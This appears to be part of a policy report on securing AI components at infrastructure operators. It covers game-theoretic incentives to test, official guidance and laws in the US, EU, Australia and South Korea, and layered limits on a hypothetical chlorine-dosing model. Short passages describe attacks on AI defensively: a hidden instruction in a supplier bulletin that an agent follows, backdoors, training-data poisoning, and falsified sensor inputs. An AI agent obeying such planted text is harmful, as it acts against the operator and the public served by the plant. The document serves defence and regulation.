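An operator that could afford to check its AI may still decide that checking isn't worthwhile if its neighbours don't check theirs. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this problem using airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. The more dangerous the transferred bags, the less safety the airline gets for the money it spends on screening.

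The same can happen with two operators that exchange forecasts and files. In this example, all amounts are in thousands of dollars:

- A check costs 90 and removes all risk from the operator's own component.
- An unchecked component has a 0.1 chance of causing a direct breach at its own operator.
- It also has a 0.2 chance of causing a breach at the neighbour.
- A breach costs the victim 1,000, and each operator suffers that loss at most once.

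The table gives one operator's expected cost.

| | Neighbour checks | Neighbour doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | 90 | 90 + 200 = 290 |
| Operator doesn't check | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 |

The factor of 0.9 is there because a breach from the neighbour adds a loss only if the operator hasn't already had a direct one.

An operator saves 10 by making the same choice as its neighbour, whether that is to check its AI components or leave them unchecked. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both operators checking or neither checking, because neither operator gains by changing its decision alone. But each pays 90 if both check and 280 if neither does.

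A check is worth less beside an unchecked neighbour because it may prevent a breach that the neighbour would have caused anyway. On its own, the check saves an expected 100. With the unchecked neighbour, there is one chance in five that the loss happens regardless, so the check saves only 80. In general, if *c* is the cost of a check, *p* the chance of a direct breach, *q* the chance of one from the neighbour and *L* the loss, there are two stable outcomes when

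$$p(1-q)L < c < pL$$

In the example, that means a check that costs between 80 and 100. At 90, two operators can solve the problem with a believable promise to check, because each prefers to check as long as the other does. At 110, a promise would not be enough. Both operators would still be better off if they both checked (paying 110 each instead of 280), but each could then save 10 by secretly stopping.

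#### How realistic are the numbers?

In the example, a breach spreads more often than it strikes directly. Kunreuther and Heal rule this out for computer viruses, because a computer has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. The numbers suit harm that the first operator passes on without suffering it, such as a corrupted forecast that affects only the neighbour's planning. If *q* is equal to *p* at 0.1, the range with two stable outcomes shrinks to between 90 and 100, so the problem would be rare for two operators.

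It becomes much more common in a large network where one breach can reach everybody. With 20 operators and *p* and *q* both at 0.1, a check is worth 100 to an operator whose 19 neighbours all check, but only about 13.5 to one whose neighbours don't:

$$pL(1-q)^{19} = 100\times 0.9^{19}\approx 13.5$$

Any check that costs between 13.5 and 100 then has two stable outcomes. As the network grows, the value of being the only operator that checks falls towards zero.

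The same formula shows how a group can escape the bad outcome. If a check costs 60 and 15 of the 20 operators have committed to checking, each of the other five gains by checking too, even if the remaining four never do. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when some operators' commitments tip the others into checking if costs and risks differ between operators.

A more serious weakness of the model is that its check works perfectly. Real checks miss problems, especially backdoors. If a check prevented only half of an operator's direct breaches, it would save at most 50, and no operator would pay 90 for it, whatever its neighbours did. Better checks would therefore lead to more checking even if they cost the same.

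Operators would also check more if they had to pay for the damage they passed on. In the two-operator example, Kunreuther and Heal's liability rule would make a check worthwhile at any cost up to 300, because the operator would count its neighbour's expected loss as well as its own. But Kunreuther and Heal doubt that courts could apply the rule cheaply, since it took investigators months to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Tracing a bad forecast through three companies' software could be just as hard.

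### The operator that cares least

In the game, an operator either checks a component or doesn't, but operators also decide how much to test. Varian shows that in a weakest-link system, the operator with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how much everyone tests.

For example, a large and a small water company share a maintenance network, and its security depends on whichever company's AI component has been tested less. If that component has had *x* days of testing, the yearly chance of a breach is 0.2/(1 + *x*), or 20% with no testing. Testing costs each company $1,000 a day. A breach would cost the large company $50 million and the small one $500,000.

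| | Days of testing by each company | Yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| What the small company would choose | 9 | 2% |
| What the large company would choose | 99 | 0.2% |
| What is best for the two together | 70 | 0.3% |

The small company stops at nine days because a tenth would cost it more than it saved. The large company would like to do 99, but it also stops at nine because extra days achieve nothing while the other component has had only nine. Nine days each is the best stable outcome, but the companies could get stuck at a lower one. If both did three days, neither would gain by doing a fourth alone.

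The small company has good reason to stop at nine days, since going to 70 would cost it another $61,000 and save it less than $9,000. The large company could pay for the extra 61 days at both companies and still come out about $737,000 ahead, which is one reason to consider subsidies.

Varian's model also suggests that the problem gets worse as the network grows, because a larger group is more likely to include an operator with very high costs or little to lose. If all the operators were identical, the best stable outcome would also be the best for the group. In his model, under-investment in a weakest-link system therefore comes from differences between operators, and these are large in infrastructure.

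### Do the models fit regulated monopolies?

Both models assume that an operator pays for its own checks and its own losses. A power company with a monopoly may be able to recover some of either from customers through its tariffs, if its regulator agrees. That changes the first game, depending on what the company can recover:

| What the utility recovers from customers | Its cost for a check | What a check saves it | Result |
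|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 80 to 100 | Two stable outcomes |
| 80% of the cost of checks | 18 | 80 to 100 | Always checks |
| 80% of losses | 90 | 16 to 20 | Never checks |
| 80% of both | 18 | 16 to 20 | Two stable outcomes |

The saving is lower when the neighbour doesn't check. Tariffs therefore don't automatically remove the problem. A regulator encourages tests by funding them, but discourages them if it refuses to fund them and later approves the repair bill.

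There seems to be no public evidence on how regulators treat the cost of testing AI, so it is unclear which row is most common. Dragos says some organisations fail to monitor their control networks because boards or regulatory commissions limit security spending. If regulators treat AI tests the same way, the utility has to pay for them from its own profits.

Unlike an airline's customers, a monopoly's customers also can't leave. A blackout may cost them far more than it costs the company, so the company may test too little even if it has no neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal treat losses to outsiders as a separate reason for regulation. City water departments and public hospitals have no shareholders, and their managers may care more about public blame than about money. The models can count blame as part of the loss, but nobody can measure it well enough to predict whether a particular water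 department will test its AI.

Security rules may matter more than tariffs. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found in a 2025 survey that regulated industrial sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. The difference may be partly due to operator size, since large operators tend to face more rules and have more money.

### Should basic defences come first?

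An operator that hasn't changed its default passwords could reasonably leave its AI untested for now. In his article for Dragos, Lee writes, "You cannot protect yourself against the unknowns if you cannot handle the knowns." He argues that attackers are already inside industrial networks that nobody monitors, and that operators need to be able to see what is happening there before AI makes those networks more complex.

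Good evidence supports putting basic security first. The attackers in Poland needed only ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over Half of Organizations Report Serious OT Security Incidents* cites a 2025 SANS survey on how attacks on OT happen, in which the most common answer, given by 58% of respondents, was a compromise of office IT. According to a SANS Institute article on Dragos's 2026 report, intruders moved quickly through undivided networks, while a well-divided network made the same intrusions slower and easier to manage.

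Lee also reports that organisations with comprehensive visibility of their OT contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be better prepared in other ways, so monitoring probably explains only part of the difference.

An operator might skip AI tests altogether because they would cost more than they are expected to save. Suppose an operator has $100,000 to spend, and a serious breach would cost it $5 million. Dividing its network would cut the yearly chance of an ordinary breach from 10% to 5%, which saves an expected $250,000. Testing its AI for the same money would cut the yearly chance of an AI-related breach from 1% to 0.5%, which saves an expected $25,000. The operator should divide its network first, and the AI tests wouldn't be worth $100,000 even if it had money left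 over.

But Lee's first recommendation is governance that tests and validates AI as strictly as operators have always tested control systems. The budget also combines AI checks into one expensive package, though some cost very little. Removing an assistant's access to records it doesn't need, for example, may take an afternoon.

Several exposures also remain after an operator has secured its network:

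- *Staff send data out.* An engineer pastes a network diagram into an approved assistant. The firewall sees an authorised employee using a permitted website.
- *The account is genuine.* The thieves who used Drift's stolen tokens got into customer records through a connection that the customers had approved themselves.
- *The attack is ordinary text.* A hidden instruction in a supplier's bulletin contains no malware for a scanner to find, and the agent that follows it uses its own valid login.
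- *The tampering happens elsewhere.* An intruder at a weather service can spoil a demand forecast without entering the operator's network.
- *The supplier disappears.* Lee expects a shake-out among AI companies, and even a perfectly monitored plant would have to manage without a model that its supplier had switched off.

The first two have happened to businesses in general, but the evidence for the third and fourth in infrastructure comes mostly from experiments and scenarios. This supports spending most of a small security budget on the basics and reserving a little for the cheapest AI checks: a list of AI components, narrow permissions for them and a rehearsal of working without them.

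An operator that can't afford even basic checks on an AI component can leave it out. Crichton and colleagues recommend deciding whether an organisation is ready for generative AI before it adopts any. They also warn small providers against falling behind in using AI to detect attacks. A waterworks could therefore sensibly accept a supplier's intrusion detector that only raises alarms, and refuse an untested model that can change the chlorine dose.

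## What do law and official guidance require of operators?

A water utility that installs a supplier's model without testing it usually doesn't break the law. Most official documents on AI in infrastructure are advisory. Most binding rules cover cybersecurity in general and apply to an AI component only because it is software, so they rarely require operators to check whether the model gives good answers.

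| Text | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Nobody | Published December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and operators | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large operators, through national laws | In force |
| US grid standard CIP-013 | Owners of the more important grid systems | In force |
| US grid standard CIP-003-9 | Owners of low-impact grid systems | In force since 1 April 2026 |
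| US guidance on bank models | Nobody directly, but bank examiners use it | Revised in April 2026 |
| NIST profile on AI in critical infrastructure | Nobody | In preparation |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | In force |
| US executive order of 26 August 2026 | Buyers and users of certain foreign grid equipment | Signed, detailed rules pending |
| US incident-reporting rule (CIRCIA) | Operators in 16 sectors | Not in force; under White House review in mid-November |
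| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Organisations whose AI controls critical infrastructure | In force |

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most detailed official advice is the guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It has four principles:

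1. *Understand AI.* Staff should know how AI fails and be able to check its output by other means, such as a second sensor or their own senses.
2. *Consider AI use in the OT domain.* An operator should first ask whether an established tool would do the job.
3. *Establish governance and assurance.* Senior managers should commit to the rules, each party should know its role, and somebody should test and audit the system regularly.
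4. *Embed oversight and fail-safes.* People should be able to see what the AI is doing, overrule it and carry on without it.

NSA (2025) summarises the second principle as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance illustrates this principle with a fictional operator that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the operator sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also sets limits, such as requiring that the model's data take up no more than 80% of the network's capacity and that false alarms be rare.

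The guidance is most concrete about what operators should demand from suppliers. CISA wants operators to obtain a list of the software in the product, details of its AI features and of where models and data are kept, warnings of unsafe output, the option to run the product without a constant internet connection, and control over when the AI is on.

Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, where quick, simple trials are enough at first. It should then move to realistic copies of the live system that include real hardware, and only then to the live system itself. CISA also recommends that the operator's own testers regularly attack the system.

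CISA wants people to take part in critical decisions and to have points at which they can step in if AI is updating control logic. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can tell its actions from an engineer's. Fail-safes should include a threshold below which the operator reverts to a non-AI system, and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

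All of this is voluntary, as the guidance's disclaimer states. Operators have to negotiate the supplier terms, which is hard for small ones. The guidance also sets no minimum number of tests or maximum error rate, so two operators could both claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of work. A court or regulator might still use the guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

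The guidance would be hard to turn into a binding rule now because regulators would have no ready-made OT standard to enforce. CISA notes that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. It also says it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

### The European Union

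#### When AI is a high-risk safety component

The "high-risk" category in the EU's 2024 AI Act includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory notes describe such a component as one that directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Their examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud data centres.

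Many of the AI components that operators use probably fall outside this category:

| AI component | High-risk as infrastructure AI? |
|---|---|
| Model that monitors water pressure and closes a valve to prevent a burst | Yes |
| Demand forecaster for scheduling power stations | Probably not, because its purpose is scheduling |
| Intrusion detector for a control network | No, if cybersecurity is its only purpose |
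| Assistant that looks up passages in manuals | Probably not, unless the supplier intends it to guide safety decisions |
| Public chatbot that an engineer uses without approval | Probably not |

The forecaster is the hardest system to classify, since a bad forecast can lead to power cuts. The Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers health or safety, so a regulator could count the forecaster as one. Suppliers can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but they have to document their reasons.

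#### What providers and deployers must do

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also ensure suitable accuracy and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to fool the model. For infrastructure AI, the provider checks its own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

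The operator is normally the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the operator controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. But it has no general duty to repeat the provider's tests on its own equipment, so it could comply without doing the local evaluation that would catch a late or faulty sensor feed.

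An operator that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both the provider and the deployer. A utility that trains its own pressure monitor therefore has more duties than one that buys a monitor, even though it knows its model better.

Serious incidents include a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, which the provider must report within two days. A six-hour blackout may not count as irreversible, but the provider would still have to report it if it caused a death or serious harm to someone's health.

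These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. Because operators keep equipment for decades, some older AI could stay outside the rules for a long time.

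#### What NIS2 already requires

The EU's NIS2 directive sets general cybersecurity rules for organisations in energy, transport, health, water, digital infrastructure and other sectors. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024, though many were late. Managers must approve and oversee their organisation's security measures. The organisation must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

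NIS2 also makes supply-chain security compulsory. Operators have to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, the quality of its products and its security practices, including how it develops software. An operator that buys an AI component without asking its supplier about security would struggle to show it had done this.

However, the NIS2 duty covers direct suppliers. If a utility buys an outage system that uses another company's online model, its direct supplier is the system's seller. A careful utility would ask about the model too, but NIS2 doesn't specify how far down the supply chain the utility has to look. The LiteLLM attack started with a scanning tool that many of the affected organisations had probably never dealt with directly.

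### The United States

#### The power grid

NERC writes the grid's reliability standards, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. These standards are binding, and violations can lead to large fines. CIP-013, the supply-chain standard, requires a utility to have a plan for security risks when it buys systems for the grid. The plan has to cover how suppliers will report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the utility will check that software is genuine and unaltered, and how both sides will control remote access.

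CIP-013 doesn't mention AI, but it applies to a model inside a covered control system as it would to any other software. The check that software is genuine wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the supplier signed it. Auditors check whether the utility has followed its plan, but they don't judge the contract's terms or whether the supplier kept to them, so a utility can comply even if the supplier refused everything the utility asked for.

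The standard covers only systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. A power station normally reaches medium impact at 1,500 megawatts. Twenty solar farms of 100 megawatts each could therefore all count as low impact, even though together they produce 2,000 megawatts. An attacker might hit them all on the same day, as happened in Poland.

FERC and NERC have been closing this gap. pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) explains that CIP-003-9 now requires owners of low-impact systems to know when a supplier is connected remotely and to be able to cut the connection. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, FERC has since approved another version, CIP-003-11, which includes intrusion detection and password protections for remote users. FERC cited the risk of coordinated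 attacks on many low-impact systems.

Auditors have also started to apply general rules to AI. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a FERC staff report, lists access by AI tools as an issue under CIP-004-7, which governs who may use grid systems and see protected information about them. A utility may therefore need to authorise an AI assistant's access to protected network diagrams much as it would an employee's, even though no grid standard requires it to test the assistant's answers.

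These standards do not cover local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that deliver power to most homes. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, note that the legal definition of the bulk power system excludes these lines. A small city utility that only distributes power may have no federal cybersecurity standard to meet, whatever AI it uses.

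#### Banks and hospitals

American bank regulators published guidance on "model risk" in 2011. They asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers check its design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were also expected to check models they bought, even if the seller kept the details secret. These checks are closer to systematic testing than anything in the grid standards. The guidance was never law, but examiners could criticise a bank whose weak checks made it unsafe.

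In April 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance with a version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Its detailed guidance on validation therefore covers a large bank's credit model but not its language-model assistant, which falls under more general rules on risk and suppliers. In the EU, a binding regulation called DORA has applied to banks since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts, obtain audit rights for important services and plan how to leave a supplier.

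American hospitals of every size must protect electronic patient data and assess the risks to it. A rule that took effect in May 2025 also requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. In 2024, only 57% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had checked all or most of their models for bias. No equivalent general rule requires a hospital to test a sepsis model's accuracy on its own patients, although the model's maker may need approval to sell it as a medical device.

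#### NIST's planned profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version tailored to critical infrastructure, but no finished version appears to have come out by December 2026. A finished version could especially help small operators, who could ask suppliers to meet it instead of writing their own requirements.

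#### The 2026 executive orders

An executive order instructs federal agencies and doesn't normally create duties for private companies unless another law gives the president that power. The order of 2 June 2026 mostly offers operators help. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs agencies to make AI security tools easier to obtain for infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Agencies are to do this partly through "binding operational directives", which apply only to federal agencies.

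The order also encourages AI developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts called for 90 days. Operators could use the time to find weaknesses in their own software before criminals have the same model, although 30 days is short for staff who can patch equipment only a few times a year.

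In July the government launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that taking part is voluntary and creates no duty to report. The order also rules out using it to create compulsory licences for AI models. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that a joint statement on AI and encryption, issued on 2 December, describes companies in critical sectors as responsible for secure services but sets no deadlines or technical requirements.

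The order of 26 August 2026 has more legal force because it relies on emergency economic powers. It lets the Department of Energy block or attach conditions to purchases of foreign-produced grid equipment linked to certain foreign entities. Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) says the order covers programmable controllers, software, firmware and remote access, among other things. An AI component in this equipment could therefore fall under the order because of who supplied it, even if it had passed every test.

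The department can also impose conditions on equipment already in use, but National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) reports that the department had not settled the exact scope when it asked for comments in September. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026) puts the lower limit at 69 kilovolts, and Business Today's *National emergency* (2026) reports that the order excludes facilities used only for local distribution.

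#### Incident reporting

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, operators would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

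The CIRCIA incident reporting duty isn't in force yet. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Some operators already have other reporting duties. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, publicly traded companies have four business days to report after deciding that an incident is material, and defence contractors with security clearance have 72 hours.

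The new reporting rule may not cover many AI failures. According to National Law Review, an incident counts only if it "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or its information. Poisoning a forecasting model's training data would meet that test if the effects were serious enough, but a power cut caused by model drift would not, because nobody broke in. Staff often can't tell poisoning from drift at first, so some operators may not know within 72 hours whether they have anything to report.

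#### Montana

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers, but it also contains one of the few American rules written specifically for AI in infrastructure. If an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the organisation that deploys it must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

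The law imposes a light duty. The organisation can write the policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The law requires no particular test. The duty also depends on the word "controls", so it probably doesn't cover an assistant that advises an engineer on which switch to open.

### Australia and South Korea

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act regulates infrastructure by asset. Operators of many kinds of important assets need a written risk programme covering hazards that include cyber attacks and suppliers, and a board or similar body must approve a report on it every year. The programme must follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, which the operator can choose. Operators must also report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. These rules already apply to an AI component that creates a material risk, without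 needing to define AI. But the operator decides which risks are material, so one that hasn't thought about its AI may leave it out.

South Korea regulates the AI itself, as the EU does, but its law has been in force since January 2026. The AI Basic Act treats some systems used in energy supply, drinking water, health care and transport as "high-impact". Businesses that develop AI or offer services based on it must manage the risks, provide for human oversight and keep records. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An organisation that only uses another company's AI in its own work may count as a user and have few of these duties, so a water utility may have fewer obligations than the company that supplies its AI.

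### Who and what fall outside

| Sector | Main binding rules in the US | Main binding rules in the EU | Important gap for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | NERC standards | NIS2; AI Act for safety components from December 2027 | Local distribution in the US; most forecasters |
| Water | Risk assessment and emergency plan every five years for systems serving over 3,300 people | NIS2; AI Act for safety components from December 2027 | No US rule on testing or buying AI |
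| Hospitals | Protection of patient data; reasonable efforts against biased decision tools | NIS2; AI Act for many medical devices from August 2028 | Local accuracy tests |
| Banks | General safety rules that examiners enforce | DORA; AI Act for personal credit scoring from December 2027 | US model guidance omits generative AI |
| Transport | Security directives for major pipelines and railways | NIS2; AI Act for road-traffic safety from December 2027 | The AI Act's infrastructure category doesn't list railways |
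| Telecoms | Outage reporting | NIS2; AI Act for safety components from December 2027 | No general US security standard |

Size thresholds exclude many small operators. NIS2 mostly leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. Australia's rules cover water companies with at least 100,000 connections. The proposed CIRCIA rule would generally exempt small businesses but require certain kinds of operator to report whatever their size. A water works with four staff serving 2,500 people would probably fall outside all of these rules.

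Such exemptions make sense because regulating every small operator would take a lot of work to protect relatively few customers. Roughly four in five American community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, but together they supply less than a tenth of the people on community systems. The case for exemption is weaker if a small operator shares a remote-access network with a large one. The Polish attackers got into a heat and power plant through a wind farm, and a threshold based only on each site's size would not have accounted for that connection.

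The rules don't cover some uses of AI, even at large operators. Intrusion detectors, forecasting tools and assistants can affect a control room without being safety components or controlling anything directly. General cybersecurity rules cover the computers these tools run on, but not whether their output is correct.

### Should minimum standards be binding?

A binding minimum could assure each operator that its neighbours will carry out checks, which advice can't do. That assurance matters when an operator's own checks are more useful if its neighbours check too. A binding minimum could also make suppliers disclose information that small customers lack the bargaining power to get.

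NERC's standards for the grid were still voluntary when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada in August 2003. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards, and recommended making them compulsory. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, as POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) notes. In July 2026 FERC likewise turned NERC's voluntary schedule for writing data-centre standards into a legal requirement.

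The SANS survey mentioned earlier, in which incidents did less harm at regulated industrial sites, also gives binding rules some support.

A binding rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. A 2018 US law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their cyber risks. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 didn't fully comply with the law. Some still had default passwords. The national rate of noncompliance could be lower, because the agency may have inspected systems it already suspected.

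#### Cost

In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged this in court, partly because of the burden on small systems, and the agency withdrew the requirement within months. Industry has also objected to CIRCIA's scope and cost, according to MeriTalk.

The objection is strongest for testing, which costs small operators far more per customer than large ones. Putting the duty on suppliers, as the EU's AI Act mostly does, avoids much of this problem. Operators would still pay through higher prices, but they would share the cost and would only have to do local evaluation themselves.

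#### Box-ticking

NERC wrote in 2024 that more than 1,800 organisations keep records to show they comply with over 100 standards. Staff who collect evidence for auditors have less time to look for real weaknesses. NERC suggested that AI might help review the evidence.

Experience with CIP-003-9 supports both sides. According to pv magazine USA, most organisations had some control over suppliers' remote access before the standard took effect and often lacked only the documents to prove it, so much of their extra work was paperwork. But operators couldn't map every connection, and some couldn't tell whether a supplier was connected at a given moment. An operator in that position has a real security problem, and having to produce evidence would reveal it.

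Box-ticking would probably be a worse problem for AI because yes-or-no rules suit it poorly. An auditor can easily check whether an operator has tested a model, but would need to understand both the model and the plant to judge whether the tests were good enough.

#### Rules that age quickly

Infrastructure rules take years to write, while an online AI model can change several times a year. The SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached thousands of organisations through a trusted supplier's update, became public in December 2020. CIP-003-9, which pv magazine USA presents as a response to the attack, took effect more than five years later. FERC has only recently approved grid standards adapted to virtualisation, a way of running several software computers on one machine that ordinary data centres have used for about two decades.

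Attacks may also become faster than the rules were designed for. Google's head of threat intelligence told Congress in June 2026 that existing industry standards are built around human response times and can't cope with attacks by AI agents (Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Google sells automated defences, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but a 72-hour reporting deadline would do little to stop an attack that is over in minutes.

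Politics can also change the rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which had included testing and reporting requirements for developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The August 2026 order on grid equipment revives a 2020 order that his predecessor had rescinded. An operator that expects a rule to disappear has less reason to spend money complying with it.

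Regulators can make rules last longer by requiring a result and leaving the method open. After a criminal cyberattack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to take detailed security measures. Companies complained that some of these didn't suit their control systems. A year later the agency rewrote the order around outcomes, such as keeping an attack on office computers from stopping the pipeline, and let each company propose how to achieve them. But such rules require more judgement from inspectors and more expertise from operators, which small operators may not have.

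#### What a minimum could contain

The objections are much stronger against detailed testing rules than against a short list of basic duties. Rules could reasonably require an operator to keep a list of its AI components, know which ones can affect a physical process, be able to run without them, and report serious failures whether or not an attacker caused them. They could also require suppliers to disclose AI features and give notice before changing a model. None of these duties depends on how a particular model works, so they shouldn't become outdated quickly, and an inspector can check most of them by asking for a demonstration. Meeting them would still take a small operator some staff time, and wouldn't show that its model was accurate.

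Some people want to go further and regulate AI companies more like infrastructure operators. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the US to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, but requiring a developer to test its model for a water utility that uses it would take a separate law.

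## How can a network limit the damage from its weakest component?

A network can contain a weak component so that its failure does little harm elsewhere, or it can help the weakest operator improve. In the example with 20 connected operators, making the careless one as careful as the rest cut the network's yearly risk from 33.9% to 18.2%. Barriers that stopped only half of all breaches from spreading would achieve the same. But the careless operator would still have a 20% chance of a breach, and its customers would be no safer.

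### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues define bounded deployment as deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the effects of an error can spread. Many operators don't know whether their AI is bounded. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey on AI threats to industrial systems, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), is that the providers of the AI platform, cloud hosting and automation each know their own part, but none of them documents what the combination can do.

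Suppose a water works buys an online model that recommends a chlorine dose every five minutes. The usual dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre. After a storm the river is dirtier, and the dose has to rise to 2.5. One day an attacker corrupts the model, and it recommends 8. (All the figures are illustrative.)

The works could send its readings to the model through a data diode, a device that carries data out of OT but not back in. The model's recommended 8 then appears on an office screen and never reaches the dosing pump. This protection fails if somebody adds a second connection or staff type the recommended number into the control system. Updates and project files also have to get into the plant, often on USB drives or engineers' laptops. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named such media as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier.

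The works may have bought the model for automatic control, which a diode also rules out. The alternative is segmentation, dividing the network into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. A former president of the International Society of Automation explains in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that this blocks embedded AI from communicating outside its zone unless the operator has explicitly allowed it. The corrupted model then can't reach the pumping stations or a neighbouring company, but it can still send the dose of 8 because the works has allowed the connection that carries doses.

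Narrow permissions limit what the model can do over that connection. Its account should be able to change the dose and nothing else, so that it can't switch off an alarm or reprogram a controller. But the model could still set an unsafe dose. Permissions also tend to grow, for example when a technician gives the account full rights while fixing a fault and forgets to remove them.

The next layer does check the dose. Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change and flag anything unusual. A limit of 4 milligrams would reject the 8. If the model sent 4 instead, a cap of 0.2 milligrams an hour would spread the change over 12.5 hours, giving staff time to notice. These limits offer no protection if the model's account can edit them. A dosing pump too small to deliver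 more than 4 milligrams is safer still, because software can't change its size.

A cleverer attacker would falsify the reading of how cloudy the river is instead of tampering with the model. The model would then miss the storm and keep recommending 1.5. That is the usual dose, so it is within every limit, and there is no change for a cap to slow or a person to approve. The works needs a measurement that the model doesn't use, such as the chlorine left in the treated water. If that falls too low, a simple rule can raise the dose whatever the model recommends. The attacker would have to falsify both readings to prevent this.

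### How segmentation fails

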